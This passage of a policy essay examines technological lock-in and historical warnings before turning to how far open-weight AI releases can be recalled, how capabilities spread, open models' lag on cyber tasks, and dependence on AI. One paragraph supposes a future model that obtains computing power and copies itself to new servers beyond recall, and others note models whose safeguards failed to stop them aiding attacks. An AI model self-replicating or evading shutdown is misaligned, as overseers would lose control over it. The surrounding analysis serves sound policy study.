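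Correcting this is much cheaper early than late. On the first day, a total subsidy of about 63, spread over the first twenty users, would make B as attractive as A, and B would then grow by itself. Once A has 100 users, the same correction costs about 435. But B looks like the worse choice on the first day, so a government faces Collingridge's dilemma: it has to spend the 63 before anyone has seen that B is better.

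### Did the wrong keyboard win?

The most famous real example is the typewriter keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the QWERTY layout to Christopher Sholes, an inventor who rearranged the letters on his machine to stop its metal typebars from jamming. The United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY typewriters at the start of the 1880s, and rivals with no typebars and more sensible layouts soon appeared. But when touch typing arrived, people learned it on QWERTY from the start. Offices bought QWERTY machines because trained typists could use them, which gave new typists a reason to learn the same layout.

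By the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY, just as better engineering removed the original reason for it. Changing a machine's layout was getting cheaper, but retraining typists was still expensive, so makers of rival machines began to offer QWERTY too. David concluded that competition had led the industry to standardise too early on "the wrong system". His evidence included US Navy experiments from the 1940s with the Dvorak keyboard, a layout designed for speed. In those experiments, the gain in efficiency repaid the cost of retraining within ten days.

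That evidence turned out to be poor. *The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is worse than Dvorak. According to Puffert, the paper showed that the most dramatic claims for Dvorak rested on dubious experiments, and it cited studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2–6% at most. Puffert also reports that Donald Norman, an ergonomics specialist, estimated the advantage at about 10%. Even that may not justify retraining everybody.

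Liebowitz and Margolis also raised a more general objection. In later work, they separated inferior outcomes that people could have fixed at a worthwhile cost from those that nobody could have foreseen or that would cost more to fix than the change was worth. They argued that only the first kind is a market failure, and that nobody had found a convincing case of one. If B is better, its owner can sell it below cost to the first users and raise the price later. In Arthur's example, the 63 would be an investment. Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996) argues that the modest version of path dependence amounts to little more than the claim that some things are durable, while the dramatic version implies that people can't trust markets.

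*At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* (David, 1999) responds to skeptics partly by questioning who should bear the burden of proof. Deirdre McCloskey, an economic historian, had asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists had not switched if another keyboard was better. David considered this test circular because it assumes that markets correct every failure worth correcting. He also saw no reason to exempt people who think the losses are small from having to prove it. Puffert adds that, in the cases usually cited, people couldn't see far enough ahead to choose the better path.

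More recent evidence weakens David's example further. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, argue that Sholes chose the layout skilfully, by putting letters that rarely occur together on neighbouring typebars. They report a test using the 145,000 words of Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*. Neighbouring typebars would have struck in succession only 146 times if the book were typed on an early QWERTY machine, compared with 2,358 times with the Dvorak layout.

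QWERTY was probably a good answer to the jamming problem, so it's a poor example of a market choosing a bad product by accident. But the layout stayed in use after the problem was gone, which fits Arthur's account well. He wrote in 1983 that the most common real case was a technology that people adopted for good reasons and could not easily abandon when conditions changed.

Liebowitz and Margolis make the stronger case about keyboards, but their remedy works less well for dangerous technologies because it depends on someone being able to profit from selling the better product. When a harm falls on outsiders, as air pollution does, buyers have little reason to pay extra to avoid it, so the seller can't recover the investment. A window for action can also close because a harm is too expensive to fix, a case that Liebowitz and Margolis wouldn't count as a market failure.

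### When institutions resist change too

Gregory Unruh's *Understanding carbon lock-in* (2000) applied increasing returns to the whole energy system. Carbon lock-in is his term for the way fossil-fuel technologies and the institutions around them reinforce each other. When demand for electricity rises, for example, regulators approve new power stations and let utilities earn a return on them. Cheaper and more reliable power then encourages people to find new uses for it, and demand rises again. Universities train engineers for the existing system, and unions and trade associations defend it. An alternative technology has to compete with this whole system, not only with the power station, so it may fail even if it is good and cheap.

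Britain's coal wagons, which Puffert describes, show how strong this resistance can be. The economist Thorstein Veblen was already mocking the little wagons in 1915. Research by Peter Scott suggests that replacing them with modern ones would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56% and given society a return of about 24%. But mines and other private owners held many of the wagons, and the law required the railways to carry these at set rates or compensate the owners. Most of the savings would also appear only after the railways had replaced a large share of the wagons.

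Britain kept using the wagons until it nationalised both the mines and the railways after the Second World War, and then replaced them quickly. This looks like the kind of fixable failure that Liebowitz and Margolis doubted anyone could find, although Puffert notes that Scott didn't estimate the cost of changing the law sooner.

The age and normal life of equipment therefore don't reliably predict the response lead time. Institutions can keep a technology in use long after its machines have worn out, as they did with the wagons. But a political decision can end it much sooner than an engineer would have predicted.

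### Five warnings and what followed

The histories in this table show how long warnings took to produce binding rules. Most of that delay came before anyone had decided to act, so it isn't the same as the response lead time.

| Case | First credible warning | First binding rule | Delay | Already committed by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | 1974 | 1976 (US research funding) | 2 years | No known harm |
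| CFCs | 1974 | 1978 (US sprays), 1987 (treaty) | 4 and 13 years | Decades of ozone loss |
| Tobacco, US | early 1950s | 1966 (warning label) | about 15 years | Illness from years of smoking |
| Nuclear weapons | 1946 | 1963 (partial test ban) | 17 years | A nuclear arms race |
| Asbestos, UK | 1898 | 1931 (factory dust) | 33 years | Cancers that appeared decades later |

The quickest response was to recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genes from different organisms. In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments, because nobody knew whether bacteria altered this way could spread disease. Scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed on precautions under which most of the work could resume. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines that bound the laboratories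 it funded. The NIH relaxed them within a few years, as experience made the worst outcomes look less likely.

A similar informal understanding failed in 2018, when a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first genetically modified babies. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (2026) notes that scientists had already agreed such births were neither safe nor justified, but no binding rules backed the agreement. China made the practice a crime only afterwards. Berg's request had needed a small field to cooperate for a few months, but by 2018 a single scientist could break the consensus.

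The response to CFCs is the usual example of success. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that these gases, common in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but other uses kept growing. In May 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, soon known as the ozone hole. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. At first it required only that CFC use fall by half, but later amendments ended almost all production in rich countries by 1996.

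It took eleven years to get from a calculation to an observed hole in the ozone layer, and another eleven to end production of the gases in rich countries. The treaty avoided a much larger loss of ozone, but it came too late to prevent the hole. The gases last for decades in the atmosphere, some for about a century, and a UN-backed scientific assessment in 2022 projected that ozone over Antarctica would not return to its 1980 level until around 2066.

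The danger of nuclear weapons was evident by August 1945, when the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control, with inspections. The Soviet Union rejected the conditions and tested its own bomb in 1949. The first treaty to restrict nuclear testing came in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and it did not limit the weapons themselves.

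The response took at least seventeen years but had only three in which to work, an urgency ratio of nearly 6. Even three years is a generous estimate, because the Soviet programme was well under way by 1946. The GW Regulatory Studies Center blames the failure partly on institutions' confidence in the status quo, but its own account fits mistrust between rivals better. Even a successful response can lapse, as the Center notes the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals did in February 2026.

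Asbestos is the slowest case. It is also one of the best known in *Late lessons from early warnings*, a study of missed warnings that the European Environment Agency (EEA) published in two volumes, in 2001 and 2013. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust was harming workers. Britain first required asbestos factories to control dust in 1931, but the rules did little for people who handled asbestos elsewhere. The European Union agreed to a full ban in 1999, a century after Deane's report. Cancers caused by asbestos often appear decades after exposure, so by the time doctors could count the deaths, many more people had already inhaled dust that would later kill them.

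### Why some warnings worked

People often attribute the Montreal Protocol's success to the small number of CFC producers, available substitutes and visible evidence, and all three probably helped. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, could expect to sell the replacements. The public could also see the ozone hole on a map, but the hole's influence on the treaty is easy to exaggerate, since governments finished negotiating before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused it.

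A concentrated industry is easier to regulate, but it can also organise against regulation more easily. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) describes how American tobacco companies paid for public statements stressing doubt while their own research confirmed the danger. When the companies settled with state governments in 1998, only the four largest had to sign. The nuclear case had even fewer actors, but there was no authority above them to regulate them.

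Biologists paused recombinant DNA research because harm was possible, without waiting for visible evidence. In that case, as with CFCs, the people who had to stop didn't lose much. Biologists lost some months, and chemical companies had another product to sell. Tobacco companies and the Soviet Union had more to lose. Protecting smokers meant selling fewer cigarettes, and the Soviet Union would have had to accept an American monopoly on the bomb, at least for a time.

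This reading is plausible, but five cases are too few to establish it. If it is right, the small number of companies developing frontier AI models is less reason for optimism than it first appears. It would matter more whether those companies, and the governments behind them, could stop a dangerous activity without giving up something they consider essential.

### The lessons California's advisers drew

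In a report requested by California's governor, Bommasani and colleagues used earlier technologies to work out what a government should do about AI before it has seen the worst harms. Their main example of an early choice that lasted is the design of the internet's first protocols, which were written for a small community whose members trusted one another. By 1976 researchers had documented 339 computer crimes from a single year, with an average loss of $544,000. In 1988 a student named Robert Morris released a program meant to count the machines on the network. It copied itself out of control and compromised 5–10% of those machines within a day.

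A court convicted Morris, but the weaknesses he had exposed remained, and commercial users then built on them. Bommasani and colleagues argue that the flaws were effectively locked in by the early 2000s. They put the resulting losses to American consumers at 0.9–4.1% of GDP a year, but don't estimate how much of this loss safer protocols would have prevented. Better protocols wouldn't have stopped people from falling for fraud, for example. Engineers have since added a good deal of protection, including encryption for most web traffic, so the lock-in was expensive but not impossible to escape.

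The history of tobacco regulation shows why it matters who holds the evidence. A study in 1954 found a death rate 52% higher among smokers, but the first federal rule, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on each packet that smoking "may be hazardous". Companies lobbied for that line instead of something stronger, such as the skull and crossbones proposed in South Dakota. Weak federal rules then overrode tougher action by the states. Litigation eventually made the companies' own research public, decades after it could have done the most good.

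Oil companies followed much the same course. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute that linked carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas, and later modelling at ExxonMobil that predicted warming with 63–83% accuracy. In public, the industry stressed uncertainty. Bommasani and colleagues therefore want AI companies to disclose what they know about risks, outsiders to check it, and the law to protect employees who speak up. They also want governments to count models and simulations as evidence, since people can predict the great harm a nuclear weapon would do without seeing one explode.

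These measures would mostly help governments recognize dangers sooner. They are useful when a company knows something the government doesn't, as in the tobacco and oil cases, but less useful when the company doesn't know either. They also wouldn't have helped with the Baruch Plan, because both sides already understood the danger. Bommasani and colleagues avoid claiming that AI companies share the motives of tobacco companies. They also note that developers can test AI systems in isolation and control their release more tightly than anyone could control the early internet.

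### Hindsight and false alarms

Histories like these make early warnings look more reliable than they were at the time. People write about asbestos because the factory inspector was right. There must have been many other worried inspectors whose reports nobody remembers, because the harm they feared never happened. Hindsight also affects which date we give for the first credible warning. The 1974 warning about CFCs was, at the time, a calculation about chemistry that nobody had yet observed in the upper atmosphere.

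Bommasani and colleagues deliberately chose moments when regulation could have changed the outcome. This is a sensible way to look for missed opportunities, but a government can't use it to estimate how often new warnings will turn out to be true.

For the EEA's 2013 volume of *Late lessons from early warnings*, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that critics had described as false alarms. They concluded that in only four had regulators acted against a danger that turned out not to exist or to be far smaller than they had thought: the 1976 US swine flu vaccination campaign, the restrictions on the sweetener saccharin, the restrictions on irradiated food, and the response to southern corn leaf blight, a maize disease. In the rest, the risk was real, the evidence was still unsettled, nobody had regulated, or the dispute was about trading one risk for another.

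This is good evidence that critics are too quick to call warnings false alarms, but the rate of 4 in 88 doesn't apply to warnings in general, because the 88 cases were all accusations against regulation. Mistaken warnings that regulators ignored, of which there may be a great many, could not be among the four. Some of the unsettled cases may also turn out to be false alarms when better evidence arrives.

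Even with hindsight, some cases are hard to classify. David expected the world to spend about $300 billion repairing the millennium bug, a fault in old software that stored years as two digits and might have failed in 2000. Little went wrong on the day. The repairs may have prevented serious failures, or the danger may have been smaller than people feared. Nobody knows what would have happened without the precautions on recombinant DNA, either. But if that warning was a false alarm, biologists paused some experiments and worked under stricter rules for a few years, which did far less harm than ignoring the warning about asbestos.

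## Which AI capabilities cannot be recalled once developed or released

An AI developer can withhold a model and release it later, just as the biologists who paused recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 could resume them whenever they chose. But the developer can't always undo a release. Whether it can depends on who has a copy of the model weights and on what people have already learned from building or using the model.

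### From a hosted model to a published method

| What exists | Who can withdraw it | Cost of withdrawal | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hosted model | Its developer | Lost revenue and stranded customers | The weights, and whatever users have already made |
| A trained but unreleased model | Its developer, who can't prove it | What the training cost | Perhaps a hidden or stolen copy |
| An open-weight model | Nobody, though websites can remove their copies | A search of private computers worldwide | Every copy that someone kept |
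| A published method | Nobody | Limits on research | The knowledge |

A hosted model runs on computers that its developer controls, and users send it requests over the internet. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, this developer can watch for misuse, ban users, strengthen safeguards as people find ways around them, and withdraw the model altogether. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that a fix to a hosted model reaches every user at once. But withdrawing the model doesn't undo what users have already done with it, and someone who used it to write a working attack program still has that program.

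A developer that withdraws a model still holds the weights, as it would if it had never released the model. It can delete them, but outsiders then have to trust its claim that it did.

In 2023, Meta gave researchers access to its Llama model on request, and a week later someone leaked the weights online, according to *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024). Meta at first fought to take the weights down, but a few months later it released the next version for anyone to download (*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, 2025). Websites that host models can still remove a dangerous one, which the *International AI Safety Report* considers a significant barrier to casual malicious users. But removal doesn't affect people who already have a copy, and they can also strip out the safeguards cheaply.

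A published method, such as a way to train a model with less computation, is even harder to withdraw, because readers already understand it and other researchers might have found it anyway. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take 100 chips in about four years at the slow rate, or in just over one year at the fast rate. Companies can slow the spread of methods by keeping them secret. OpenAI described the design of GPT-2 in detail in 2019 but published almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023. Secret methods still spread through leaks, staff who change employers and independent discovery.

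### Why training takes so many more chips than running

Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips and running it takes only a few because training requires far more computation. Language models process text in small pieces called tokens, each about three-quarters of a word. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for every token of training text, and running the model takes two per weight for every token it reads or writes.

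Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁴ operations. This is similar to the 5.8 × 10²⁴ that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates for Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model. Writing a 1,000-token answer takes 2 × 10¹⁴ operations, so training the model takes as much computation as writing 30 billion answers. A chip that manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 475 years to do the training, while 10,000 of them would need about 17 days. One chip could do the arithmetic for an answer in half a second, but running a large model takes a few chips, mainly because the weights have to fit in memory.

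The one exception is that a government might be able to limit a released model's most dangerous uses by monitoring large clusters of chips. Some models do better when they run for longer on a problem, and Barnett notes that reaching a dangerous level this way might take a large cluster. To limit ordinary use, the government would have to monitor every cluster of a few chips.

### Why nobody can prove a deletion

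If a government ordered a developer to delete a dangerous model, neither could prove the deletion to a rival government, Barnett explains. Training ordinarily leaves many copies of the weights, because the developer runs the model on many chips at once and regularly saves its progress. Tamper-proof logs would help, but someone, most easily the developer, might still recover the weights from physical signals such as a chip's power use. Spies may also have taken a copy before monitoring began.

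Nuclear inspectors have an easier job because a warhead needs uranium or plutonium, which they can weigh and which only a few conspicuous plants produce. Copying a file, by contrast, uses up no material and leaves the original unchanged.

Barnett therefore wants the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model to trigger, at the least, monitoring of what its developer's chips are running and surveillance against theft. If nobody has stolen a copy, the developer can remove the danger by deleting every copy, but proving that it has done so is difficult. A government that trusts the company might accept its word, but a rival that suspects the government of keeping a copy wouldn't.

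A future model that could obtain computing power and copy itself to new servers would be harder to recall. The research organisation RAND has studied extreme ways to stop such a model, including shutting down the global internet. Barnett cites this study and warns that even these measures might fail.

### How capabilities spread

A developer can guard its weights perfectly and still lose its monopoly on what they can do, because others will eventually be able to afford to train an equivalent. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe this with a formula:

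p = f(i)

The computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance costs less each year, as chips get cheaper and methods get better. This is called the access effect. Training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. GPT-3, a language model, cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of that.

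The performance effect is that the same money buys a better model. Everyone benefits, but the biggest spenders use it to reach abilities nobody has had before. Suppose a dangerous capability costs $1 billion to train today and the cost falls tenfold every two years, as Mosaic's claim suggests. A company with $10 million can afford it in four years, and a university group with $100,000 in eight. But by the time the company can afford it, the first developer's $1 billion buys training that would cost $100 billion today. So the leaders usually encounter new dangers first and have stronger models to defend against older ones.

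That advantage has limits. Once programs could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy, further improvement was worth little, and others caught up. Some dangerous capabilities may also require little computation from the start. Pilz and colleagues point out that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed about a thousandth of the computation used for GPT-3, and that similar tools could help people design biological weapons.

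Open weights make the wait much shorter, because the company with $10 million doesn't need to wait four years if any developer with $1 billion publishes an equivalent model. How fast a capability spreads therefore depends less on what ordinary users can afford to train than on how soon a rich developer publishes it. Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, includes a 2025 estimate that models small enough for consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year.

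### How far open models trail

Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score for general ability. By that score, the best open-weight model was an average of four months behind the world's best model between 1 January and 28 May 2026. Epoch AI measured the gap for each day by finding the last date on which the world's best model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was an average of three months.

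The "not significantly better" criterion favours open models. The researchers recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in just 5% of the recalculations. If an open model must have the higher score outright, the average lag grows to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on its release in April 2026, above GPT-5 (150.0) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had reached 153.5 in November 2025. By the stricter test, Kimi K2.6 was five months behind at release.

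Epoch AI thinks its method tends to understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. Open models do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones, and companies with closed models don't always release their best. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that outside companies sometimes run the open models they host badly, which could make the gap look larger than it is.

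For safety, open models' lag on a dangerous skill may matter more than their general score. AISI gave models 70 short cybersecurity tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also tested longer attacks on simulated networks, including one with 32 steps across about 20 machines that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On that attack, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. Open models released from January to September 2025 had lagged by six to ten months in AISI's tests.

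AISI treats the result for longer attacks as weaker evidence because it comes from only a few simulated networks. These networks also had no active defenders. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. One attempt at a simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models, compared with $46 and $1.19 with the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, respectively.

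Later estimates fall in much the same range. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI, October 2026) used a separate index of cyber ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counted the days from when proprietary models first reached a score to the release of an open model that matched it. In December, it put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

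| Estimate | Skill | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2023 to October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| AISI, 2025 | Cyber | 6–10 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 3 months (Kimi K3.1 Pro), 6 months (Ergo) |

The table can't show whether the lag is shrinking, because the methods differ too much, and it doesn't show how much the gap depends on the task. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. CAISI and AISI jointly tested a later open model, Kimi K3, and reached the same conclusion. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but could not manage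 the hardest attacks on flaws in the Chrome browser. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with the other attacks.

*php2shell*, by the security company Hacktron, describes a serious flaw in PHP, the programming language behind most websites. In October 2026 the company gave AI models a working attack and asked them to adapt it to a realistic target. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 took three and a half hours, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took just over six. The open model GLM 5.3 was still failing after twenty hours, and two other open models didn't complete the first step. This was a single task, and the gap is smaller in other tests. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* (2026) reports that in simulated break-ins run by the testing company Vals, a DeepSeek model met 73% of the objectives, compared with 81% for a restricted OpenAI model.

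### What defenders can do with a few months

In 2025, AI policy researcher Helen Toner called the interval between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". She argued that governments can't keep a capability scarce for long as its cost falls, so society should use the interval to prepare. Pilz and colleagues had earlier called it a critical period. Greg Brockman of OpenAI speaks of a "defenders window", which Lehane describes as a limited time for defenders to use frontier AI to strengthen critical systems before powerful offensive capabilities become widespread. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this idea because it sells the models that defenders would use.

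In April 2026, AISI recorded some of its largest ever jumps in cyber ability, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If open models lag by four to seven months, they would match this ability between August and November. AISI warns that the lag measured on earlier models doesn't predict whether open developers can match those jumps, so they could reach that level later.

Suppose that defenders need two months to find the flaws that such a model could exploit, one month to write the repairs and three months to get hospitals and water companies to install them. The response lead time is then six months. With a seven-month lag, the urgency ratio is 0.86 and defenders must start within one month. With a four-month lag, the ratio is 1.5 and the repairs are installed two months late. The lag is measured from when the capability appears, so any time defenders spend waiting for access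 to the closed model reduces the time they have to respond.

Bernardi and colleagues argue that people can adapt to AI as well as control the models. They compare controls on models to cutting emissions, and adaptation to preparing for a warmer climate. In their account, harm from AI takes five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use succeeds, and damage follows. Adaptation works on the last three. If criminals use AI to write convincing emails that trick staff into revealing passwords, a company can avoid some attacks by hiding its staff's contact details. It can defend against the rest by training staff and limiting who sees sensitive files, and it can make a successful theft less damaging by planting false documents among the real ones in advance. They offer these measures as illustrations and don't claim to have tested them.

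Some evidence suggests that early access helps. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to thirteen large American companies under a programme called Project Glasswing. A social media post reproduced by Mediafax summarises a study that compared them with 267 Chinese technology companies, which had no access. The thirteen disclosed about 120% more flaws in their software, roughly 36 extra per company each month. Compared with 26 large companies outside China, the gain was only about 40%. The second comparison is probably fairer, because those companies are more like the thirteen. Disclosing a flaw is only a step towards safety, since some systems stay unrepaired for months or years after a fix is available, according to Hacktron.

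Fixing a flaw can even help attackers, because programmers often publish the corrected code before users receive the update, and anyone who compares it with the old code can find the flaw. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM 5.3 turned Firefox fixes into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. For those flaws, defenders have the days or weeks between the publication of a fix and its installation, rather than four to seven months, so faster updates would help more than an earlier warning.

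In biology, the time before a capability spreads may be of little use for preparing defences. Pilz and colleagues warn that a very good protein predictor may not easily find a cure for a toxin designed with a worse one. If attack is that much easier than defence, a few months of preparation won't make the capability safe to spread. In that case, they recommend that governments prepare ways to restrict it.

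### The case for releasing weights anyway

AISI lists several benefits of open-weight models. An organisation can run one on its own machines without sending data to anybody, adapt it to its own work and rely on it to stay the same. Some kinds of safety research also require access to the weights. Bernardi and colleagues add that open models spread decision-making power and weaken the hold of a few large companies on the market. Permanence is also a benefit to users such as a hospital that doesn't want a supplier to withdraw a tool its doctors depend on.

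Supporters also argue that critics should look at marginal risk, meaning the harm people can do with a new model beyond what they could already do with existing models and software. Most releases seem to add little risk by that measure. Lehane writes that most open models compete on cost, control and speed of response, and that frontier safety rules shouldn't become a disguised way to regulate open weights. The PHP flaw supports the marginal risk argument to some extent. There were many attempts to exploit it in the days after its disclosure, but Hacktron found no convincing public evidence that anyone had done so on a large scale. Each target needed its own version of the attack, and criminals still have to turn stolen data into money and avoid prison.

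Open models can help defenders too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's AI agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a French safety organisation, calls this overstated, saying that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot.

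Papadatos seems right about hospitals, but his point counts against any spread of attack capabilities, including through hosted models that criminals trick into helping. The more serious weakness of the marginal-risk argument is that every release raises the baseline for judging the next one. If each of ten models makes an attack 10% easier than the last, no single release looks alarming, but together they make the attack about 2.6 times as easy. The argument works well for a model that only matches others already in circulation, but it doesn't justify the first release past a dangerous threshold.

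In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsiders his view of open models after "Black October", a run of critical vulnerability disclosures in October 2026. He describes it as the moment when AI's cyber risks started to materialise, but still sees the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system is working. The disclosures are weak evidence against open weights in particular, because Hacktron traces almost every prominent attack technique of that period to researchers with access to closed models.

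World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends that, where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, developers test models for dangerous capabilities before deployment and keep the ability to roll them back or shut them down. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that ability, so it has to take all precautions before release. Governments aren't well prepared to require this. Of the 24 countries the report assessed, fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements on an indicator that includes the governance of open-source AI.

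### If all releases stopped today

Climate scientists estimate that if carbon dioxide emissions stopped, little or no further warming would follow. The similar question for AI is whether the harm from models already in circulation would keep growing, level off or shrink if every developer stopped releasing new models today.

Harm from old weights could keep growing for a while because people get better at using them. They retrain a model for a particular purpose, connect it to other software or let it work longer on each problem. More people also learn that the model exists. And as the Firefox attacks show, each fix that programmers publish gives an old model new material for attacks.

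However, a model of fixed ability can find only a limited number of flaws, and fewer remain as defenders repair them. Defenders would also still have the stronger hosted models, and their lead would stop shrinking because no better open model would appear.

A made-up example shows how these forces combine. Suppose existing open models can find 1,000 flaws in the world's software. Each year defenders repair half of those that remain, and programmers accidentally create 100 new ones. The number of attackers doubles in each of the first two years and then stays constant. If harm is proportional to flaws multiplied by attackers, it develops like this:

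| Years after the stop | Flaws | Attackers (start = 1) | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 600 | 2 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 400 | 4 | 1,600 |
| 3 | 300 | 4 | 1,200 |
| 4 | 250 | 4 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 225 | 4 | 900 |

Harm rises by 60% before it falls and settles at 800, a fifth below where it started. But if defenders repair only a quarter of the flaws each year, harm settles at 1,600. Nobody has measured the real rates. For cyberattacks, a rise followed by a slow decline seems most likely, provided organisations install patches reasonably quickly.

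Other harms have no comparable fix. Bernardi and colleagues note that people have already used open models to make fake sexual images of real people and of children. Existing models are good enough for this, so even if AI development stopped, the harm would grow with the number of users until law enforcement or the websites that carry the images limited it. If a released model could help someone make a biological weapon, the risk would last as long as copies of the model did, so governments would have to control the materials instead. A California bill that OpenAI supports takes this approach by requiring companies that make DNA to order to follow federal screening standards.

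Released models resemble carbon dioxide in that they accumulate, persist after releases stop, and do much of their harm to people who had no say. In one way they are worse than the coal plants that lock in future emissions, because model files don't wear out as plants eventually do.

Released models differ from carbon dioxide emissions in how their harms add up. Each extra tonne of carbon dioxide adds to the harm, but a tenth model of equal ability adds very little, and a single model past a critical threshold might commit the world to the whole harm. A budget for releases would therefore make little sense, and governments have to judge models one at a time. Model weights also do nothing until someone runs them, whereas carbon dioxide traps heat on its own, so people can still prevent harm by stopping the attacker or protecting the target.

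An abrupt stop could also backfire, just as ending all emissions at once would remove the cooling aerosols before the greenhouse gases. If governments responded to a dangerous open model by shutting down hosted models too, defenders would immediately lose their strongest tools while attackers kept their copies of the open model.

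## How far deployed AI entrenches dependence and power

A developer can switch off a hosted model in minutes, but by then its users may depend on it. This dependence mostly makes harms slower and more expensive to reverse, and only rarely makes them irreversible. Slower reversal lengthens the response lead time, which makes the latest start date earlier.

### Four kinds of dependence

| Mechanism | Who depends on AI | A measurable sign |
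|---|---|---|
| Attachment | Individual users | The share who choose an old model when a newer one is available |
| Switching costs | Firms | The time and money needed to move a task to another supplier, or back to staff |
| Investment that assumes progress | Developers, lenders, power companies | Committed spending compared with current revenue |
| Lost skills and institutions | Professions and states | How well people do the task with the AI switched off |

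People grow attached to AI models because the models offer limitless patience and affection. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that most people can't get these from other humans. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, expects these bonds to make some people more accepting of AI, while others resist it because they feel it threatens their autonomy.

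How easily a firm can replace an AI model depends on how closely its systems are fitted to that model and whether the replacement is another model or people. Models take instructions in ordinary language, so moving a simple task to a rival model may take a day. Moving a system that engineers have spent a year fitting to one model's quirks takes longer, and handing the work back to people may be impossible if the firm no longer employs anyone who can do it.

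Heavy investment gives some people a reason to oppose a pause. Jedlička imagines an "AI-loyalist" bloc of employees, suppliers and entrepreneurs whose livelihoods depend on the industry's continued growth.

Skills can disappear before AI is good enough to replace them, because firms and students stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. Suppose a country stops training radiologists, who need more than ten years of training. There seems to be no shortage while the existing radiologists are still working. Once they have retired, the country would need at least a decade before it could do without AI, however much the government spends.

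A country can also depend on AI without ever having had an alternative. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) rated the AI strategies of thirteen African countries and the African Union. Emphasis on economic development was high in all fourteen, and attention to safety was low in six. Few of the strategies included much about dependence on technology designed elsewhere. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements of what governments wrote, which may differ from what governments do.

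### What adoption and investment figures measure

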